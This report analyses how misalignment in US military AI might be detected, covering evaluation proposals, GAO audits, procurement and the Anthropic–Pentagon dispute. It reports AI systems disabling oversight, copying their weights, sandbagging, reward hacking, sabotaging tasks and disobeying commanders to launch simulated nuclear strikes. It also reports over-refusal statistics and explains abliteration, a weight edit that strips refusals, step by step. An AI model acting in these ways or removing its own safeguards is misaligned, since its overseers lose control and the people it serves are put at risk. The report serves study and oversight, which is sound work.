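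Pistillo and Stix take reliability to mean that a model tends to behave as its developers or deployers intend, which goes well beyond the 2020 wording about testing within defined uses. By this definition, a model that schemes is unreliable however well it performs. They propose that testers try to provoke eight kinds of behaviour, including disabling oversight, copying what the model believes are its own weights (its numerical parameters) elsewhere, deliberately underperforming, sabotaging a task, reward hacking and lying about its actions.

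The memorandum's list also includes covert whistleblowing, which it treats as a security threat. Some developers and members of the public might approve of a model that secretly reported wrongdoing by its government user. Testers would therefore have to decide whose intentions count before applying the list.

Pistillo and Stix propose control evaluations for governability. These test whether the safeguards around a model could limit the damage and shut it down if it were scheming undetected. They consider such evaluations necessary because finding no evidence of scheming does not prove that there is none. Evaluation awareness strengthens their case, since a model that can tell it is being tested may hide its scheming.

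The tests would begin during development, in controlled conditions. Testers would then repeat them in realistic operational settings, starting with unclassified information and few permissions and moving gradually to higher stakes. A model that showed any worrying behaviour would return to developmental testing. Agencies would decide in advance what results they expected and compare these with the actual results. Until new guidance arrived, the Department could write acceptable failure rates into its prototype agreements with AI companies.

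This would give officials something much more definite to look for than the principles do. It suits adapted commercial models, which can plan and deceive, better than purpose-built ones. The gravel recogniser would pass every test for scheming because it can do neither. A control evaluation would be more useful for it, since that would test what happens if the recogniser is wrong and whether anyone could stop it in time.

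An acceptable failure rate is also hard to set when the failures are deliberate. A recogniser that mislabels one vehicle in a thousand at random may be good enough to use, but a model that sabotages one task in a thousand could be much worse, because it might sabotage the most important one. Apollo carries out such evaluations and would probably gain work if the government adopted the proposal, although that doesn't make the proposal wrong. NSPM-11 orders standard testing methods, but its published text does not require them to include tests for scheming.

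### How closely programmes follow the guidelines

The ethical principles depend on programme offices to apply them. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defence set out six "tenets" for putting the principles into practice, under the name Responsible AI, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since examined the results. Its *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, explains that the CDAO provides the guidance, while the armed services and defence agencies carry it out and find the staff and resources.

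GAO surveyed ten of these organisations, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the survey ran from June to August 2025, and GAO's project summaries were current to March 2026. The Department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher, so GAO warned against generalising from ten cases. The review's director, Alissa Czyz, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some of the projects were also at an early stage.

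Nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. But four officials said that no requirements for their project matched the tenets, according to EconoTimes. (NPR says more loosely that the requirements were not "aligned" with them.) Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment. Such monitoring is likely to be the only way to find a fault that no trial has revealed, like the gravel recogniser's.

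Six officials said that their teams had identified risks in using the system operationally, and four said that theirs had not. Careful teams find risks, so the six projects aren't necessarily the more worrying ones. The other four may have safer systems, or their teams may not have looked as hard. The survey recorded what officials said about their projects, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

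Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the survey responses, reports that the Marine Corps could not get Responsible AI tools in its classified environment. The Air Force complained that companies' proprietary models were not transparent about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Without this information, an official probably could not check a model's steerability.

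Central coordination was also weak. The Responsible AI Working Council, where the services and agencies are meant to solve problems together, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four organisations told GAO that, during the gap, they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble getting information about other organisations' practices while building its own governance system.

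The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and in April 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete. Meanwhile, Congress has assigned the same office to lead the model assessments under section 1533.

Programme offices are also not required to follow the tenets. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Czyz told NPR, adding that it was not a department instruction. People who build AI for the Pentagon still understand the tenets to be important.

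In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that applies across British defence. It puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022 and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. One principle requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", but a demonstration on its usual range could convince people that the gravel recogniser meets this requirement. Another requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs. This comes closer to covering misalignment, because nobody who properly understood the recogniser's outputs would think they were based on the vehicles. However, the level of understanding that counts as "appropriate" is a matter of judgement, so a British programme could also miss the fault.

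GAO recommended that the CDAO address the staffing problem and give the council a charter setting out its responsibilities and meeting schedule. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing. The Department agreed with both new recommendations in an email, but NPR reported that it had acted on neither by 22 October. CDAO officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being restructured.

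The Department's leaders have not made this work a priority. In a January 2026 speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained about staffing and committee cycles that took months or years, and said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In the AI strategy he issued that month, he told the Department to use models free of company restrictions on lawful military use, and presented this as part of Responsible AI.

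## Training models for deception, secrecy and the use of force

A commercial model that may be put to any lawful use still behaves as its developer trained it to, which usually means being helpful, honest and harmless. Military work sometimes requires different behaviour. CNAS's examples are withholding information from people without the right clearance, deceiving an enemy to protect an operation, and using force with discrimination. A military model would have to learn, as soldiers do, to do these things when authorised and to behave normally otherwise.

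Some people conclude that military training makes misalignment more likely. The argument has three premises:

- Military work needs models that deceive, keep secrets and assist violence in authorised cases.
- Training a model to do so can change its behaviour in cases that nobody authorised.
- The usual tests may not reveal the change.

If all of this is true, a military evaluator has a harder job than a commercial one before testing begins. But most of the evidence comes from experiments unrelated to defence, so this conclusion depends heavily on how far their results apply to military models.

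### How much retraining military work needs

Commercial safety training stops models from answering some military questions. EdgeRunner AI, which makes language models for military users, had US Army veterans write 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model might consider unsafe. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates et al., 2026) reports how 31 public models responded. DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at 66.7%, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 46.6% and GPT-5.2 only 4.2%. The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so the figures don't show how often refusals interrupt ordinary staff work.

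EdgeRunner's own 20-billion-parameter model, an open OpenAI model that the company had tuned for military tasks, answered just 3.0% of requests. The researchers raised this figure with abliteration, which edits a model's parameters without further training. The method takes the difference between the network's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and scales it to unit length to get a direction r associated with refusing. It then replaces a weight matrix W with W − rrᵀW, which removes the part of the matrix's output along r. In practice, software searched for the best strength of edit in each layer. The answer rate rose to 69.5%, and scores on military tasks fell by 2% on average. A stronger edit raised the answer rate to 93.1% but lowered those scores by 14.3%.

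None of this taught the model to deceive anyone, which is a serious objection to the idea that armed forces must train models in deception. A model can help an officer plan a feint while being honest with the officer, just as a commercial model can write a villain's dialogue without lying to the novelist. Secrecy may not need much training either, because a model cannot reveal a file that access controls keep from it. The need for training looks strongest for agents that deal directly with outsiders under a false identity, or that hold secrets while talking to people with different clearances. Those uses are much narrower than the planning, logistics and administration for which the Department has adopted ChatGPT Mil.

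Removing refusals could still have side effects. After the milder edit, EdgeRunner's model scored 13% lower on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while no other general test score fell by more than 3.4%. Models with emergent misalignment also tend to do badly on TruthfulQA, so the drop could be a sign of misalignment. It could also come from worse reasoning, since FitzGerald and colleagues found that heavily edited versions made reasoning errors more often. Their benchmarks measure refusals, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, so a buyer would need separate tests of whether the edited model had become deceptive or hostile.

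FitzGerald and colleagues regard abliteration as a stopgap. They would rather build military models without the training data that causes refusals, while keeping safety behaviours that do not obstruct a mission. This might avoid the damage from editing, but someone would have to decide which behaviours to keep and check that removing the others had not weakened them.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

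Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code that users had not asked for and were not warned about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

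*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls in the original experiment. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. The educational control matters most here because the code was just as bad, but the request made it legitimate. Authorised military deception may resemble the educational case more than the original insecure-code case.

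Reinforcement learning can produce a similar spread without anyone choosing bad examples. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned reward hacking in a realistic training set-up and, as CNAS recounts, also became more inclined towards sabotage, deception and cooperation with malicious users. An armed force that rewarded a general-purpose model for completing missions could have the same problem if its simulator had loopholes, even if it never trained the model on deception.

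Researchers disagree about what causes emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow misbehaviour makes it misbehave more broadly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) sorts the explanations into three groups: a latent "misaligned persona" that fine-tuning strengthens, the intent that the training data imply, and properties of the training process. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues for treating the effect as ordinary generalisation from data and dropping explanations that treat models like people. For defence, the cause matters because training a model on lawful and clearly explained deception might do little harm if implied intent is responsible, but the explanation may offer less protection if the training process is.

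The effect may also be more fragile than the early results suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it very sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure the models almost at once. Much of this depended on the length of the answers, and when the lengths were evened out, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work that found the effect across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. It seems safe to say that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour, but not that a given military dataset will. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that researchers have several quick ways to realign an affected model, but someone must notice the fault before these can help.

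A small experiment in 2026 was closer to the military case. Anthropic had refused to let the Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the researchers wanted to know whether training a model for such uses would also change its behavior elsewhere. They fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter open model on three sets of 3,000 questions with bad answers. Another model then graded the fine-tuned model's replies to open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

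| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25% |
| Mild disregard for privacy | 0.25% |
| Severe disregard for privacy | 11.25% |
| Rash autonomous action | 0.00% |

The surveillance result supports the argument, but the autonomy result doesn't. The autonomy dataset covered autonomous activity in general, so the experiment did not test weapons training. The answers in all three datasets were also bad advice, and a model trained on lawful strikes under human orders would learn something different. The model was far smaller than a frontier model, and the researchers did not train a comparison model on harmless data of the same form. They expected the autonomy data to cause some misalignment and were a little surprised when it did not. A larger dataset or model might have changed the result in either direction.

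### Faults that appear only in the right setting

Military fine-tuning would probably mix a little sensitive material with a lot of ordinary text. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing can hide misalignment instead of removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the user in a prompt was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

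Models trained on insecure code behaved in the same way. Even when harmless conversations made up only a tenth of their training data, they gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test. But when they were also instructed to format answers like computer code, a model whose training data was only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations afterwards worked much better, and reduced the rate to about 0.4% even with the coding instruction. At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where models acted as agents.

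For a military model, the cue might be anything that looks like military work. A tester using standard civilian questions would see a well-behaved model, and the misbehaviour would appear when a headquarters used it. The misbehaviour might also extend beyond the subjects covered in training, since the models in these experiments misbehaved broadly once the cue was present.

A military organisation that does its own fine-tuning has an advantage in detecting the spread, because it has the training data and can write tests that resemble it. Dubiński and colleagues think that a tester who has not seen the bad training data is unlikely to guess the cues. A company that supplied the original model may know nothing about the extra training, particularly if the data are classified.

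### Labelling behaviour as authorised

If bad conduct spreads because of what it implies about the model, telling the model that the conduct is allowed might stop the spread. Inoculation prompting uses this idea. Developers add to the training examples an instruction that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, and leave it out once the model is in use.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit its training data by changing its behaviour either everywhere or only in a particular context. Attaching an instruction to every bad example makes the context-specific change easier to learn. For reward hacking, CNAS similarly suggests that a model given permission to cheat does not learn to treat cheating as a transgression, and so does not become more transgressive in general.

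The results have been good enough for commercial use. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the method reduced misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90%. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used the method in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole almost every time while a hint was present in training, and almost never after the researchers removed the hint. The wording seems to matter, since *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that instructions unrelated to reward hacking worked much worse than ones that encouraged it.

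Anthropic can drop the permission to cheat after training because it never wants the finished model to cheat. An armed force, by contrast, would want its model to deceive on authorised occasions, so it would have to keep using the label that marks them. The model's behaviour with the label would then matter as much as its behaviour without it.

One of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments closely resembles this situation. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction to answer trivia wrongly and handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. They then repeated the instruction and asked questions unrelated to trivia. Although the instruction limited the deception to trivia, the model gave misaligned answers to these other questions 21.6% of the time when its training answers had come from another model, and 11.6% when it had generated them itself.

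The wrong words can also trigger behaviour tied to a label. Models trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious became misaligned when told to be honest or truth-seeking. The educational control had a similar weakness in GPT-4.1. It looked aligned on the standard test, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. Military documents are full of orders, authorisations and classification markings, so a label made from that vocabulary could easily trigger the behaviour by accident.

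Two changes to training can make labels safer. When the researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers with the reasoning included, misalignment under the trivia instruction was 3.1%, compared with 6.3% when they removed the reasoning. In three open models of around 30 billion parameters, Africa and Holmes replaced the English label with a new token that users cannot type. After training with an English label, typing that label made 12 to 32% of answers misaligned in the informative comparisons. After training with the new token, typing the English wording made at most 8% misaligned.

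A military host could perhaps keep such a token and insert it only during authorised operations. Africa and Holmes did not test this use, since they removed the token before deployment. It is also unclear what else the model might do while the token was present. Their evidence suggests that the method hides the bad behaviour without deleting it. With access to the parameters, they recovered much of it in one model and about half as much in another, which is a concern for any system that an enemy might capture. The method failed on flattery and harassment, so there is little reason to assume it would work on battlefield deception.

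A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on matched sets of military exchanges: deception with proper authority, the same deception without it, and honest answers. They could then test each copy on civilian questions, military questions and orders that merely resemble an authorisation. The experiments above used code, recipes, trivia and sports advice, and most did not involve reinforcement learning. CNAS notes that research is limited on whether military settings make misbehaviour more likely. Armed forces are better placed than companies to do this research because they have realistic material and people who know what a valid order looks like.

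### Rewards for winning

Purpose-built systems raise a simpler problem. A program that learns to fly a fighter in a simulator will pursue whatever its reward measures, and the reward may leave out something a pilot would take for granted. The program has no general character that bad training could damage, and it cannot lie to its operators because it cannot talk.

DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials are an early example. Eight teams built programs to fly simulated F-16s in close combat with guns. In the final event in August 2020, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced Air Force pilot five to nil. The program relied heavily on accurate head-on gun attacks, which Air Force safety rules forbid in training because of the risk of collision. It also had perfect information about its opponent's position.

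The program did what its developers wanted by the standard of the contest, but a squadron that needed its aircraft to return might have called the same behaviour misaligned. The behaviour was easy to spot because pilots were watching and knew the rule. A program that exploited an error in the simulator's physics would be harder to catch, because it would appear to fly very well until it flew a real aircraft. Testing in combat simulators therefore requires people who can judge how a program wins as well as how often.

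A more dramatic example is hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. Its operator sometimes vetoed a strike, so the drone killed the operator. When it lost points for that, it instead destroyed the communications tower the operator used. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation, and Hamilton then said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment.

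The story is a reasonable illustration of reward hacking, but it is not evidence of how real drones behave. For it to happen, the developers would have to include the operator and the tower in the simulator as things the drone could attack, let the drone learn that attacking them increased its reward, and keep training it. Someone reviewing the simulated flights would have many chances to notice the attacks.

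Stories like this one may also affect language models through their training data. CNAS cites evidence that fictional accounts of misbehaving AI in training data contribute to misalignment. It extrapolates from this general finding to suggest that the familiar plot of military AI turning on its operators could create real risks in defence. But the training data also contains law-of-war manuals, military histories and many stories about disciplined soldiers, and it is unclear which of this material a military prompt would bring out. Dubiński and colleagues suspect that inoculation works less well when a model already strongly associates a behaviour with malice. This gives some reason to take CNAS's suggestion seriously, because weapons could carry such an association. If they do, commercial models would have the same latent problem, but civilian users would seldom trigger it.

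### Escalation in war games

Researchers have used war games to study how language models might advise commanders, a more likely role for them than flying fighters. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models act as leaders of simulated nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five showed a statistically significant initial escalation. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally turned to violence or nuclear weapons, sometimes suddenly.

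Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival powers. Each turn, they announced an intention and privately chose an action. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when the game's random accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model ever used any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor gesture to surrender.

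GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. A tester who had tried only games without deadlines would have thought the model rather passive.

Models chose nuclear use much less often than Payne's did in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, which covered arms control and proliferation as well as crises. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22%. Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns and could lose, which may explain much of the gap.

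These results don't show that the models were misaligned, because calling a model misaligned requires knowing what its developer or user intended. Payne's models played leaders in a contest that one side would win, and the rules allowed them to bluff. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further when they were high. Deceiving a simulated enemy is weak evidence that a model would deceive its own commander. The models may also have recognised that they were in a game.

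Poor judgement often explains a model's aggression better than a wrong objective does. In Payne's games, threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, so a model that relied on them often failed to achieve its goals. Models also misread opponents whose behaviour changed near a deadline. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. This suggests a real difference from human judgement, but doesn't show whether a wrong objective causes it.

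Some of the escalation looks like unreliability, because a model with a settled aim of escalating would presumably give more consistent answers. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. For DeepSeek, 78% of the nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. They also report that in other work, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese, the comparison studied in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

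A consistent model can still be unsafe. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in crises and also chose nuclear use most often. Most models favoured nuclear options more when advising North Korea than when advising any other country, which could be a bias or a fair reading of how North Korea behaves. Jensen and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no correct answers or human baseline for comparison.

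Disobedience is better evidence of misalignment. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments by Xu and colleagues (2025) on 12 models, in which models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes. The supervisor's intention was explicit, so bad strategic judgement alone cannot explain the result. A model might still have misunderstood the command or lost track of it, and repeating the runs with different wording would help to check this.

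Future war games could distinguish between these explanations by giving each model a commander's intent and firm limits on force. A model that repeatedly crosses a limit it can state correctly probably has the wrong objective. One that crosses it only occasionally may be unreliable, and one that stays within it but chooses losing strategies has poor judgement. Armed forces already run war games with officers, who could play the same scenarios under the same orders. This would provide the human baseline that Jensen and colleagues lacked.

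## Buying AI: contracts, deadlines and access to the developer

A war game may reveal that a model ignores the limits its commander sets, but the supplier has to respond only if the contract requires it. The contract also determines how much officials can learn about a model's training. For an adapted commercial model, it is often the Department's only leverage over the people who could retrain it.

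### Three ways to buy

Militaries traditionally buy through a formal programme. A military service writes down what it needs, senior officers approve the document, and a contractor builds to it, often over many years. Testers work largely from the written requirements, so the people who write them strongly influence what the tests cover. The gravel recogniser would meet a requirement for 95% accuracy on the usual range, but would probably fail one to identify vehicles on unfamiliar ground.

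Until 2025, a joint process called JCIDS identified and approved needs across the services. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025) reports that the Department abolished JCIDS that August, and that the council of vice chiefs that ran it would stop validating the individual services' requirements. Each service therefore has more say over its own standards.

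The middle-tier route, which Congress created in the defence authorisation act for 2016, is for systems that a service can prototype or field within five years. These programmes skipped the joint process even when it existed. The service running the programme approves the requirements and most of the test strategy, although the Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, oversees some of these programmes. Officials who have promised a delivery date so have more influence over how much testing the system gets before then.

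A middle-tier programme can use an "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract that mostly falls outside the federal acquisition rules. The Department and the company therefore negotiate the tests, the intellectual property rights and almost everything else. In mid-2025 the Department signed prototype agreements of this kind with four AI developers, each worth up to $200 million. Such agreements attract companies that dislike government accounting rules, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) warns that they carry a risk of less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts.

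| Route | Who decides what to test | What the buyer learns about training data and methods |
|---|---|---|
| Formal programme | The service that writes the requirements, with independent testers on larger programmes | Depends on the contract, with the strongest rights where the government paid for development |
| Middle tier | Mainly the service running the programme | Much the same, but with less time to negotiate or study the material |
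| Other transaction | The Department and the company, by negotiation | Whatever the company agrees to disclose |

A frontier developer has usually trained its model at its own expense before the Department seeks to buy it, so the government has little automatic claim to the training records. The government can request them under any of the three routes, but it has to think to ask, and the company can refuse.

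### Thirteen purchases under review

GAO's April 2026 review shows how often four agencies failed to ask in 13 AI purchases, which involved 44 contracts and agreements. Four of the purchases were military: the Maven system, which searches imagery for possible targets; an Air Force chatbot; targeting software for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle; and Project Linchpin, which provides the Army with AI infrastructure and testing. GAO chose the cases for variety, so they cannot show how common a problem is among AI purchases generally.

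Maven is the clearest military example. The Department first funded it without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability as fast as possible. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and they have been adding metrics and performance requirements to later contracts. They also gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to a larger purchase. Such trials are also a sensible way to look for misalignment, since a buyer can most easily reject a system before coming to depend on it.

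Some of the most experienced officials told GAO that the government should prioritise owning data over owning algorithms. They are probably right for detecting misalignment, since the gravel recogniser's fault is easiest to see in its training images. But securing the rights is difficult. Maven's staff met for two days with lawyers and contracting officers on the subject and still wanted more training afterwards.

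The case closest to the gravel recogniser is a civilian one, a model that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought to assess disaster damage from aerial images. Officials noticed that it struggled to distinguish types of dwelling, and expected further errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of what they had said, and FEMA continued with the vendor for another year. Another FEMA team used an existing contract to save time, then found that the contract's terms did not allow the team to require testing after the award.

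Guidance from the White House budget office recommends that agencies test with data that the vendor cannot see and that resemble real use as closely as possible. Hidden data would stop a vendor from training to the test, but would expose a wrong objective only if the buyer also varied the right test conditions. Officials at the government's standards institute told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist.

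None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, because their policies did not require it. All four, including the Department, accepted GAO's recommendation to start doing so. Until they do, one programme office can find a fault in a vendor's model and another can buy the same model without hearing about it.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out its priorities for buying AI in a strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. It requires the CDAO, the Department's AI office, to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". A Barrier Removal Board, set up by the under secretary for research and engineering, meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification"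 among the possible blockers, alongside contracting, hiring and data sharing.

The board could therefore waive many of the requirements that might catch misalignment. Directive 3000.09 and the Responsible AI tenets are Department policy, so the board's authority seems to extend to them, although the strategy mentions neither. The board could not waive the model assessments that Congress ordered in section 1533. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders may not learn which tests a programme skipped.

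The strategy's best-known sentence, which Hegseth echoed in his January speech, says that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". The strategy doesn't define "alignment", and elsewhere it uses "aligned" and "aligns" only for agreement between policies. The sentence may be about misaligned models, as readers in AI safety take it to be, or it could mean that offices should go ahead before everyone agrees. Either way, an official who wants to delay a model for more testing has to argue against the secretary's stated preference.

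The Department argues for speed because military AI is a race, because models improve so fast that one a few months old is a handicap, and because people learn more from using a system than from planning for it. Parts of this approach would help detection. The strategy calls for feedback from operators "within days not years", which a crew needs when its recogniser labels a farm shed as a tank. It also requires modular systems, with enough documentation for another company to connect a replacement. New models sometimes fix old faults, too. GPT-5.6 Sol often failed OpenAI's test of staying within an authorised target, and GPT-6 Astra passed it, so a slow buyer would have kept the worse model for longer.

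Critics reply that the administration is removing safeguards faster than it replaces them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, makes this complaint about the national security memorandum that followed in June. The group's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum gives only "lip service" to consistency with constitutional rights and privacy law. The critics' best evidence on detection is that serious faults can stay hidden for months. Anthropic held all the records of the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6, yet did not find it until August. A customer with less access would have had little chance of finding it in a 30-day review.

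The strategy's measures of success add to the problem. The CDAO ranks projects by speed and impact, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and what it contributes to the mission. A chatbot that flatters its users or hides its failures could do well on usage. A programme office could then win funding for a flawed system, much as a reward-hacking model scores well without doing its task as intended.

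The strategy also gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. LexBlog noted early on that the Department had not released the wording, and the Department does not appear to have released it since. Civilian agencies may adopt similar terms. Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) describes a draft clause that would license the government to use an AI system for any lawful purpose during the contract.

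A developer's usage policy restricts the customer, but it can also contain information about the model's limits. Anthropic's policy describes the prohibited uses as ones for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". If the Department removes such a restriction, it loses the developer's warning unless it gets it in another form, such as a list of known weaknesses. The Department could require that list without giving the company any say over operations.

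### The dispute with Anthropic

The disagreement over lawful use went to court, and the case produced an unusually detailed public account of how a developer and the Department share control of a model. Most of that account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

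Anthropic based its proposed limits partly on how Claude behaves and partly on the company's values. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The company thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended when used for surveillance. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose, and that some uses of AI undermine democracy even if the law does not yet address them.

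The Department answered that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool, and that no supplier should have a veto. According to WFMD, a Pentagon spokesperson denied that the Department wanted mass surveillance or weapons without human involvement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later told the court that Anthropic had suggested officials could call the company for an exception to one of its limits. Having to make that call in the middle of an operation would be a serious weakness.

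Only the part of this dispute about Claude's behaviour concerned misalignment or unreliability, and tests could have helped settle it. Both the Department and Anthropic would consider it a fault if Claude gathered more data than an analyst asked for. A joint trial could measure how often that happens, but it could not settle who should decide about surveillance. The two sides argued over both questions in one contract clause, which made it harder to deal with Claude's behaviour separately.

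Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 27 February to accept the Department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formalised on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

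Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Department had relied on two different laws. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's measures while the case continued. In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation during what it called "an active military conflict".

The government's argument changed during the California case. Michael warned in the original memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not, and the government did not rebut it. Once Claude Gov is running on the Department's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type. A monitor gives prompts a risk score, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Department and its cloud providers test each new model on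 prompts that imitate real work before approving it, and Anthropic does not supervise the tests.

The government then argued that the danger was the next version, which Anthropic could poison before delivery. Its lawyers told the court in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department had to be able to trust their supplier. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes part of this argument. The lawyers also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

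This is close to an admission that the Department's acceptance tests might miss a deliberately altered model from any supplier. Anthropic's experiments with hidden triggers also suggest this. An accidental fault may be easier to find than sabotage, because nobody is trying to hide it. Still, a buyer who cannot rule out planted behaviour by testing should not be very confident of ruling out a wrong objective that arose in training. Trusting the supplier does not help with a fault the supplier doesn't know about. The Northern District of California observed that the government's record contained no discussion of its ability to test each model, and no explanation of why testing would fail to reveal hidden biases.

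On 27 August Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process, and misapplied a law aimed at covert sabotage by adversaries. The Department could still choose another supplier. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

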